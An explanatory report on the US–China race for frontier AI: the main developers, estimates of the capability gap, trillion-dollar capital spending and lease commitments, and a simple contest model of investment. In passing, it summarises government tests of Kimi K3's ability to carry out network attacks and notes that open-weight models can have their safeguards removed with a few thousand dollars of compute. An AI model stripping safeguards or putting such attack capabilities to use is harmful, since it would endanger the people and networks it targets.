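# The United States–China race for advanced AI and its trillion-dollar investments

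## Who is competing, and for what

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to use it in their economies and armed forces. Private companies do most of the building. A handful of American firms lead, backed by spending commitments in the trillions of dollars. Dozens of Chinese firms are some months behind, with less money and fewer advanced chips. Their government has had a national AI plan since 2017. People use the phrase "the AI race" to mean different contests, which causes much of the disagreement over what either government should do.

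### The vocabulary

A model is a program that a company trains on huge amounts of text, images and other data until it can write, reason, program or operate other software. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Compute is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that developers have steadily improved performance for at least a decade by using more data and compute.

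Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Experts disagree about the timing. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an official who promises to win at super intelligence may not mean ASI.

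Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Unlike the other dangers of the competition, it would give no country an advantage.

### The companies and the two governments

Only a few American companies are in the race. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) names three that exist to build models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and several large companies that started in other businesses, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The competition at the frontier is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, own data centres and rent out their computing power, and Nvidia designs most of the chips inside them.

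China has many AI developers, some with unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by mid-July its market value was $65 billion, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have their own model families, as does Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Gul considers the number of developers a strength, because one or two failures would not take China out of the contest. Having so many presumably also leaves each with a smaller share of a limited supply of good chips.

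American frontier companies mostly keep their models on their own servers and charge for access, while many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run.

Neither government builds the leading models itself. Washington licenses chip exports, speeds up permits for data centres and power plants, and tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Beijing sets targets in national plans. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), it also keeps loss-making developers going with state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

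### How far apart the models are

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are still behind the best American ones. Recent estimates of the lag range from two to nine months. Government tests put the lag at four to eight months for models released in the spring and early summer. These tests deserve the most trust because they use the same tasks for models from both countries.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many standard tests into one index, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about level with a model that OpenAI had released six months before it, in December.

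On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, the building of the visible part of websites and apps. It did worse at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws to exploit in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests, but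 differences that large are hard to attribute to chance. Chinese models can catch up in one ability while remaining behind in another, so any single measure of the gap is an average.

Even in hacking, though, the lag has been shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model in that comparison. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026.

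The autumn estimates are harder to interpret. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap had fallen to about 3 per cent, from 9 per cent in May. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which had put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March. The two figures cannot be measuring the same thing, and a percentage gap in test scores is a poor guide to how long catching up would take. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put that time at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese state research academy, was more reserved and pointed to weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use.

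On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that China's models could no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their main evidence was a new Z.ai model that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months before. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, but access had changed, because anyone can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. A week later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, partly because of American export controls.

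A Chinese state newspaper and committees that want tougher measures against Chinese AI both have reasons to describe the gap between US and Chinese AI as small. Comparisons by release date are also flawed because they cover only models that outsiders can use. When a company holds back its best model, the gap looks smaller than it is.

### Five contests under one name

The AI race can mean, among other things, a competition for the best model or for the most compute. The American lead is clearer in compute. JPMorganChase's survey of the competition, *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), rates hardware as the clearest US advantage, though exposed supply chains and China's faster-growing energy supply limit its value. Chinese developers have nonetheless narrowed the gap in models with less compute by being more efficient, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in September in *Chinese AI labs are tightening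 the gap with the US*. American agencies say that Chinese developers also trained on the outputs of American models.

JPMorganChase describes an American bet that the most capable models will bring a lasting advantage, and a Chinese bet that cheap, good-enough AI throughout factories, services and export markets will count for more. There are signs that the Chinese bet is succeeding with software developers. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies. That ranking does not count the many people who go straight to an American company's own service. Still, Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thought the American bet could be losing ground to the cheaper alternative. Stanford's index, as summarized by Caixin Global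 (2026), shows the same split, with the United States ahead in notable models (50 to 30) and private investment, and China ahead in research publications and robots.

Outsiders know least about military use. AI capability can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, if at all, and Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. The hacking tests come closest to a public measure, but they cover a small part of what an army might want.

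The contests over models, compute, use and military strength have no finish line. A country that falls behind can catch up, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025. Except in war, the country in second place still gets most of the benefit. A hospital in Chengdu, for example, is no worse off if a hospital in Ohio has a slightly better model.

The race to superintelligence, unlike the other contests, could plausibly have a finish line. AI systems already do an important share of the engineering that goes into new AI systems. If they came to do nearly all of it, each generation would speed up the next, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months might then widen until the other country could not catch up, and some writers think the leader could go on to dominate the world. Others doubt it, because even brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.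 The political scientist James Fearon argues that a state could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect spies to take any breakthrough abroad before it decided the contest. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the idea that this race has a finish line is still conjecture.

Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that American administrations have disagreed about whether the race has a finish line. He writes that Biden's officials saw a race that a country could lead but never win, while Trump's see one that the United States can and should win. Xi Jinping's call to "take the lead and win advantages" sounds closer to Biden's view. JPMorganChase reads the Biden years differently, saying that officials focused so heavily on restricting China because they feared irreversible consequences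 if it reached AGI first, which implies that they also saw a finish line.

### From 2017 to late 2026

- 2017: China publishes a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: the Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model, and American technology shares lose about $1 trillion in value.
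- July 2025: the Trump administration issues its AI Action Plan, with the subtitle "Winning the Race".
- Summer 2025: Beijing answers with "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the economy.
- Early 2026: China adopts a five-year plan that stresses AI and self-reliance in chips.
- April 2026: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- September 2026: American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models.
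- November 2026: the two House committees report that Chinese models are already in wide use across the American economy.

### Three positions

Some argue that the United States must win the race. Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The two House committees similarly argue that America should build a rival to China's open-weight models and deter others from copying American models.

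Others argue that racing is self-defeating. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons: the country that starts the race may be overtaken, it may frighten its rival into war, and haste may weaken safety practices until humans lose control of the technology.

A third group doubts that both sides are racing, or at least that they are racing toward the same goal. Werbach notes that AGI matters less to China's leading developers, who treat AI as a means to other ends. Rendall and colleagues combine this view with the second. They think that China does not yet seem determined to build superintelligence, and that American haste could provoke it into trying.

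These positions differ on separate steps in one causal chain. The larger the prize that investors and officials expect, the more they will spend to reach it first. Once companies have spent heavily, their fortunes become a national concern, and each government starts to help its own developers and obstruct the other's. The rivalry then affects safety decisions, such as how long to test a model and whether to release it. Those decisions, and what each government believes about the other's aims, affect whether the two can agree on limits and verify that both keep them. If China is not racing toward superintelligence, the American case for haste is much weaker, though competition for chips and customers would continue.

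## How spending on AI grew from billions to trillions of dollars

In 2020 the largest American cloud companies spent about $97 billion on buildings, computers and other long-lived assets. In 2026 four of them plan to spend up to $740 billion, mostly on data centres, and five have signed contracts worth more than $3 trillion for the years ahead. China's largest technology companies will probably spend about $140 billion this year. People often compare or add up figures that measure different things, which makes the race look bigger or more lopsided than it is.

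### What each figure measures

Capital spending is the money a company spends on assets it will use for several years. Listed American companies must report it every quarter, so it is the best guide to how much they are building now. Spending commitments are contracts for future leases, purchases and energy. They are better evidence of what a company expects to need than of what it has built.

Venture funding is money that investors pay a young company for a share in it. A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In March 2025 OpenAI announced $40 billion of new funding at a valuation of $300 billion. It could spend only the $40 billion. Valuations can also collapse without any data centres closing. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology shares, lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez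 (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, attributed the fall partly to worries about AI spending.

Announced plans are the least reliable spending figures. In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a venture that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The partners do not have to publish a running total of their spending. By December 2025 Stargate was building a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that would use power on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, according to S&P Global (2025). Since Oracle is a partner, at least some of the $500 billion should already appear in Oracle's leases and capital spending.

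The same overlap occurs throughout the industry. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI company that trains models. The AI company signs a $10 billion contract for computing power with a cloud company, which orders $10 billion of chips to fulfil the contract and pays for them a year later. The press could report $10 billion of venture funding, $10 billion of new business for the cloud company, a $10 billion purchase commitment and $10 billion of capital spending. These add up to $40 billion, although the cloud company bought only $10 billion of chips.

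Customer contracts are already a very large part of this chain. In autumn 2025, customers had contracted to pay Microsoft $392 billion in the future, Amazon's cloud business $200 billion and Google's $155 billion, according to S&P Global. The cloud companies will use some of this money to pay for their own commitments.

### Capital spending from 2019 to 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft together spent $73.5 billion in 2019 and almost $97 billion in 2020, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (2021), an annual review of this spending by the blog Platformonomics. The longest series for the years since is *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, from the investment company Vanguard. It covers "hyperscalers", the industry's word for the biggest cloud companies, but does not list them.

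| Year | Capital spending in Vanguard's series | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (part estimate) | $777 billion | +87% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet total spending fell slightly in 2023. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* explains that Amazon's cloud business and Meta both cut their capital spending in the first year after ChatGPT's release, while Google took more than a year to speed up construction, despite declaring an internal emergency. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner, moved first and raised its spending by 45 per cent in 2023. Data centres take a long time to plan and equip, so the surge appears in the companies' accounts only from 2024.

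Epoch AI added up the spending reported in filings by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle, and found that it grew by 72 per cent a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, spending doubles about every 15 months.

Four companies account for most of the spending. The 2025 figures below are from Platformonomics and the 2026 plans are from Quiroz-Gutierrez. Where a company gave a range, the figure is the upper end.

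| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $220 billion | 63% |
| Alphabet | $91.5 billion | up to $205 billion | 124% |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | about $170 billion | 44% |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | up to $145 billion | 101% |
| Total | $416 billion | up to $740 billion | 78% |

SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion more, bringing the total for five companies to $828 billion. In the third quarter, all five except Microsoft spent more on such assets than their businesses brought in. Several banks, including Bank of America, expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

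Planned spending for 2026 has risen during the year. Early guidance from the four big spenders totaled about $645 billion, nearly $100 billion less than the October figure. But some of the increase will buy no extra computing power. According to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*, Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips had become more expensive. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) observed that by the spring, executives were complaining more about component prices than about a lack of capacity.

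Only part of the money goes to AI. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, trucks and satellites, and only $96.5 billion of its 2025 total went to the cloud business. Some of the cloud servers also do ordinary work such as storing files. Epoch AI notes that companies describe AI as the main reason for the growth but don't disclose its exact share.

Some counts make the opposite error with Microsoft by leaving out finance leases, an arrangement close to buying on credit, through which it acquires many of its servers. These leases came to $29 billion in 2025, about a quarter of its total. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives Microsoft $83 billion for 2025, while Platformonomics gives it $118 billion. The two totals for the whole group are still almost the same, at $411 billion and $416 billion, apparently because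 one adds Oracle and the other adds finance leases, which happen to be about equally large. The widely quoted figure of "about $410 billion in 2025" is therefore a fair approximation, but people who quote it may be counting different companies.

The four big spenders together took about 25 years to spend their first trillion dollars, and a year later the total was $1.6 trillion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13 per cent of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30 per cent in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Stock analysts expect their share to reach 52 per cent by 2028.

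### What is in the $3 trillion

On 30 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not started yet, nearly all of them for data centres. The other $1.9 trillion is for orders of things like chips, equipment and energy. Alphabet has committed the most, at more than $1 trillion, followed by Meta at more than $800 billion.

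The total has grown very fast. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* gives a similar count of about $2.4 trillion in July, but it covers only four companies and excludes Oracle, so not all of the difference is growth. The data center leases are easier to compare. They passed $700 billion in March, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026), and had reached $1.09 trillion by early August.

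That August figure is from Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026), which also breaks it down by company. Microsoft had signed $329 billion of leases that had yet to begin, Meta $279 billion, Oracle $260 billion, Amazon $137 billion and Alphabet $85 billion. Alphabet has the most commitments but the smallest lease total because it mostly orders equipment for itself, while Microsoft and Oracle rely much more on buildings that others will build and rent to them.

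Alphabet alone had spending commitments of $811 billion at the end of June, almost $500 billion more than three months earlier. They covered chips, data centres, electricity, inventory and content licences, according to *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*, Wallstreetcn's Chinese digest of a Bloomberg report. Only about $201 billion was short-term. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's commitments had reached $1.08 trillion by October and stretched past 2031.

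Alphabet disclosed these orders separately from its capital budget, but adding the two would count some spending twice. A chip that Alphabet has ordered but not yet paid for is a commitment now and becomes capital spending when Alphabet pays for it. The $3 trillion therefore already includes a large part of what these companies will spend in 2027.

Some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as Meta's hardware orders, content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, and the warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles that Amazon leases. The five companies also report their commitments differently, so their figures do not add up to a precise total.

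In August, Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported a different measure that also came to about $3 trillion. This was Morgan Stanley's estimate for seven companies, the same five plus the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and it includes $1.1 trillion in leases and $1.7 trillion in purchases. The total probably counts some chips twice, because Nvidia and Broadcom order parts to make chips that the cloud companies have ordered from them.

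Companies can also pay to get out of commitments. Axios notes that they could renegotiate the contracts, and that it is unclear how long they will take to spend the money. In late 2024, for example, Microsoft slowed its building and abandoned leases for gigawatts of capacity, but it sped up again soon afterwards. The $3 trillion is best understood as what these five companies expected to need as of autumn 2026, and they will try to pay less if demand for AI is lower than they expected.

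### What a long lease costs per year

Oracle has committed $260 billion to leases that generally run for 15 to 19 years, so the annual cost is much smaller than the total. If it paid the same amount every year, it would pay $13.7 billion a year over 19 years or $17.3 billion a year over 15. The early payments will be smaller because rents usually rise over time and the leases begin at different dates between Oracle's 2027 and 2029 financial years. By comparison, TechRadar reported that Oracle planned about $50 billion of capital spending in its 2026 financial year.

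A payment due in 2043 is also worth less than the same payment today, because money set aside now would earn interest until then. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, 17 yearly payments of $15.3 billion are worth about $160 billion on the day they start. Accountants cannot add the full $260 billion to Oracle's debts, because companies record a lease as a liability only when the building is ready for use, and then at its discounted value.

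Meta's newest leases look similar. According to BTW Media, the company signed another $68 billion of data centre leases in July. They run for 18 to 20 years, which works out to between $3.4 billion and $3.8 billion a year.

If all $1.3 trillion of leases ran for 15 to 20 years, they would cost the five companies between $65 billion and $87 billion a year, around a tenth of what the four big spenders plan for 2026. Some leases run for as long as 30 years, so the annual cost could be lower. The leases therefore make the headline total much larger without adding much to any one year's spending. They matter more as a risk, because the companies owe rent whether or not customers come. The purchase orders will affect spending more than the leases over the next few years.

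### The forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that persuaded many people in Washington and Silicon Valley to think about AI spending in trillions of dollars. He forecast that total AI investment could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027. He also expected the largest cluster of chips linked to train a single model to cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about one gigawatt in 2026, cost hundreds of billions and draw ten gigawatts in 2028, and cost over $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts by 2030. The 2030 cluster would need more than a fifth of the electricity that the United States produced when the essay was published.

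The essay's forecast of annual AI investment has held up very well. The essay projected about $500 billion for 2026, and five American companies alone plan to spend up to $828 billion. Some of that is for things other than AI, such as warehouses and rockets, but the rest probably still exceeds the forecast. A forecast of a trillion dollars for 2027 now looks ordinary for a bank.

The essay's first step for clusters has roughly come true. Stargate's site in Abilene is gigawatt-scale, and Platformonomics puts the cost of Hyperion, Meta's data-centre project in Louisiana, at $27 billion. Nobody has built anything close to a trillion-dollar cluster, but the essay's forecast for one was about 2030. The $3 trillion in commitments doesn't show that one is coming, because the money is spread across many sites, five companies and up to three decades.

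Aschenbrenner projects about $8 trillion of annual investment in 2030, while the analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's series level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If the analysts are right, a single trillion-dollar cluster in 2030 seems very unlikely, because it would take most of a year's spending by all the big cloud companies combined.

But analysts have been too cautious before. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extended the existing trend to project $770 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026, while analysts expected slower growth. The companies' current plans, including Oracle's, are close to that projection.

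### What China spends

Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports that the rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to raise their capital spending from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027. Moody's expects six American companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026.

The companies' own numbers are consistent with this. ByteDance has doubled its plan for 2026 to more than $70 billion, according to Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*, which would make it by far the biggest spender in China. NextFin News reported that Alibaba and Tencent together spent more than 120 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in the second quarter, and that Baidu spent 11.4 billion yuan. If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu kept up that pace for a year, they and ByteDance would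 together spend about $150 billion.

That is probably a little too high, because the quarter was unusual. About 51 billion of Tencent's 59 billion yuan was advance payment for computing power. Tencent had spent only 32 billion yuan in the first quarter, according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026). Alibaba is speeding up as well. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 32 billion a quarter, and it is now spending nearly twice that. Its chief executive, Wu Yongming, has suggested that the total could exceed the plan.

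Blackwood's *Data center build-out in China* gives a lower estimate of $84 billion by 2027 for AI infrastructure spending by Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. ByteDance's plan alone now accounts for most of that, so the estimate is either out of date or uses a narrower definition.

Depending on which companies are included, the big American companies spent roughly six to eight times as much as the big Chinese ones in 2025 and will spend about five to six times as much in 2026. Blackwood's figure for Chinese spending in 2027 would make the ratio twelve if American spending reached a trillion dollars, but the higher Chinese estimates fit the recent accounts better. The $3 trillion is not comparable with China's $140 billion because it covers decades of contracts rather than a single year.

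A broader measure shows a much smaller gap. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) put AI-related investment at about 4.9 per cent of American GDP in 2025 and 3.5 per cent of Chinese GDP in 2024. Since American GDP is roughly $30 trillion and Chinese GDP roughly $19 trillion, that is about $1.5 trillion in the United States and $650 billion in China, a ratio of a little over two to one. The measure must include far more than the data centres of a few giants, because the American total is more than three times what the four big spenders spent in 2025.

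Chinese investment also seems to depend less on a few very large companies. Frost and colleagues found that the largest listed AI companies made up 21 per cent of listed companies' capital spending in the United States in 2024 and only 1 per cent in China. The Chinese share leaves out ByteDance, the country's biggest spender, because it is not listed. Even so, comparing only the largest companies probably makes China look weaker than it is.

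Price differences also make spending hard to compare. Land, construction and electrical equipment generally cost less in China, so a Chinese budget buys more of everything except advanced chips, which Chinese companies often can't buy at all or can get only in weaker versions. The figures also omit some of the computing power Chinese companies use. When a Chinese company rents servers in a foreign data centre, it records the rent as a running cost, while the data centre's owner records the capital spending.

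### Private and public money

In the United States, almost all of this money is private. The $828 billion planned for 2026 comes from companies' profits, borrowing and shareholders. Stargate is also a private venture, although its founders announced it at the White House. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

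The federal government contributes through a 2025 tax law that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax. In addition, the federal government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, just over 1 per cent of what the five companies plan to spend this year.

In China, too, the largest known sums come from companies rather than the state. Four private businesses, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, account for most of the totals above. But the government pays for much that those totals leave out. It has financed a national chip industry since 2014, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes. The main state chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, for its third phase in 2024. The fund will invest that money over many years in chip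 factories and equipment of all kinds, so the sum is not a measure of one year's AI spending.

Local support is even harder to count. About 80 per cent of the competition for state support in China takes place at the local level, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, though that figure covers industrial policy in general, not only AI. A city may offer a data centre cheap land and electricity or a loan on easy terms without recording any of it as AI spending. The support is also unpredictable. A third of the industries that receive it get it for just one year, while a quarter get it for more than a decade.

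Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much all this adds up to. The state almost certainly pays a larger share than in the United States, but it is unlikely to pay enough to close the gap in data-centre spending. To match the four big American spenders in 2026, Beijing would have to add about $600 billion to what China's technology companies are spending. That is around 3 per cent of China's GDP, and subsidies of that size would be very hard to hide.

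## How a larger prize changes what companies spend and risk

Companies are spending at this rate because they expect AI to earn much more than it costs. Published estimates of the prize range from about $200 billion to more than $30 trillion a year, partly because they measure different things. The larger the prize a company expects, the more it can justify spending to win it, and the more it expects to lose from a delay. Debt and leases add to the pressure because payments are due on fixed dates.

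### How large the prize might be

The highest estimate comes from Anthropic, which has shares to sell. In August 2026 the company was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market", the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, was worth more than $30 trillion a year, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic reportedly started from all the work that AI models could do, in effect counting the wages of the people who do it now. World output is about $120 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to workers, so Anthropic's figure is about half of all the wages in the world. SpaceX has put its own market at $28.5 trillion.

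Neither company is likely to earn anything close to this. Customers would replace workers with AI only if it cost them less, and competition would push the price down toward the cost of running the models. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, pointed out that many businesses may choose specialised models built on cheap open ones. He expects professional investors to look at nearer targets, such as Anthropic's reported aim of almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1 per cent of the addressable market.

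At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. In an economy of $32.5 trillion, that would eventually be worth about $230 billion a year, less than a third of what four companies plan to spend in 2026. He based the estimate on what AI could do in 2024, so it is probably too low now.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use companies' spending to infer how productive AI must become. They expect the five big American companies' capital spending in 2027 to be about seven times its 2022 level. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to its productivity. For the 2027 spending just to break even, AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive. That jump alone would add 5 percentage points to American growth by 2030.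 When the model includes further jumps of the same size, with even odds of one in each of two years, the total rises to as much as 58 points.

The method shows how large a prize would justify the spending, but it assumes that the companies have judged the prize correctly and invest only to earn a return. In a race, a company may also spend to stop a rival from taking its customers.

### A simple model of the contest

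Economists often model this kind of rivalry as a contest that only one competitor can win. Suppose n equal companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their total spending, S. A company that spends x expects to gain Vx/S − x.

The company keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. An extra dollar adds V(S − x)/S², so the company stops when this equals 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, which means that S = nx, and the result is:

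x = V(n − 1)/n²

Two rivals therefore spend V/4 each. With a prize of $10 billion, each spends $2.5 billion for an even chance of winning and expects a profit of $2.5 billion. If one company halved its spending, its chance would fall to one in three and its expected profit to about $2.1 billion. If both halved their spending, the odds would stay even and each company's expected profit would rise to $3.75 billion, but each would then gain by spending a little more than the other.

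If the prize is $10 trillion instead, each company spends $2.5 trillion. The rivals and the odds are the same, but a budget that would have been reckless with the smaller prize is now far too small to compete.

Now suppose that each company has a government that wants it to win. The government values victory at G and offers the winner contracts or other rewards worth that much. It also pays a share s of the company's costs, perhaps through tax breaks or cheap land. The company is then competing for V + G and pays only 1 − s of each dollar, so it spends:

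x = (V + G)(n − 1)/(n²(1 − s))

| Situation | Each company spends | All companies spend |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of $10 billion, two rivals | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Prize of $10 trillion, two rivals | $2.5 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Prize of $10 trillion, five rivals | $1.6 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Prize of $10 trillion, two rivals, governments add $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $10 trillion |
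| The same, and governments pay 20% of the costs | $6.25 trillion | $12.5 trillion |

The subsidy in the last row saves the companies nothing. Each still pays $5 trillion of its own money, and the odds are still even because both get the same help. A subsidy from only one government would change the odds. In the $10 trillion contest without government rewards, a company whose government paid half its costs would spend $4.4 trillion and win two times out of three. Its rival would spend $2.2 trillion, slightly less than before. The rival's government might well respond with its own subsidy, which would make the odds even again at a higher level of spending.

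These numbers are only an illustration, since real AI companies don't compete for a single prize and several already have large revenues. Their spending should depend on the gap between first place and second. If the winner got $10 trillion and the runner-up $6 trillion, two rivals would compete for the $4 trillion difference and spend $1 trillion each. A company therefore has reason to spend much more if it believes superintelligence would give the leader a permanent advantage than if it expects to share the market.

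Nobody knows how large the prize is. A company that cares only about its average result would value a one-in-ten chance of $10 trillion the same as a guaranteed $1 trillion. It could think it will probably lose its money and still consider the bet good.

Finally, companies can't borrow without limit. If five equal rivals spent $3 trillion in total, roughly what the big American companies have committed, the formula would imply a one-time prize of $3.75 trillion, far less than $30 trillion every year. Either the companies don't believe the largest estimates, or they can't raise enough money to act on them.

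### Why committed money creates pressure to release

In theory, money that a company has already spent should not affect when it releases a model, because the money is gone either way. Debts and leases can affect the timing because the company has to keep paying them, and a finished model earns nothing toward those payments while it stays in testing.

The equipment also loses value while the company waits. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion, and about two-thirds of that is for computing equipment. If the equipment is useful for five years, it loses about $15 million of value a day. The company can use it for older models or research in the meantime, so a delayed release wastes only part of that value.

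Until recently the big cloud companies could pay for their data centres out of profits. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of the five largest to exceed the cash from their operations in 2026, for the first time. Oracle was the first to have this shortfall, known as negative free cash flow, and expects it to end in 2028, Stanciuc reported. The companies are borrowing to cover the difference. They will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

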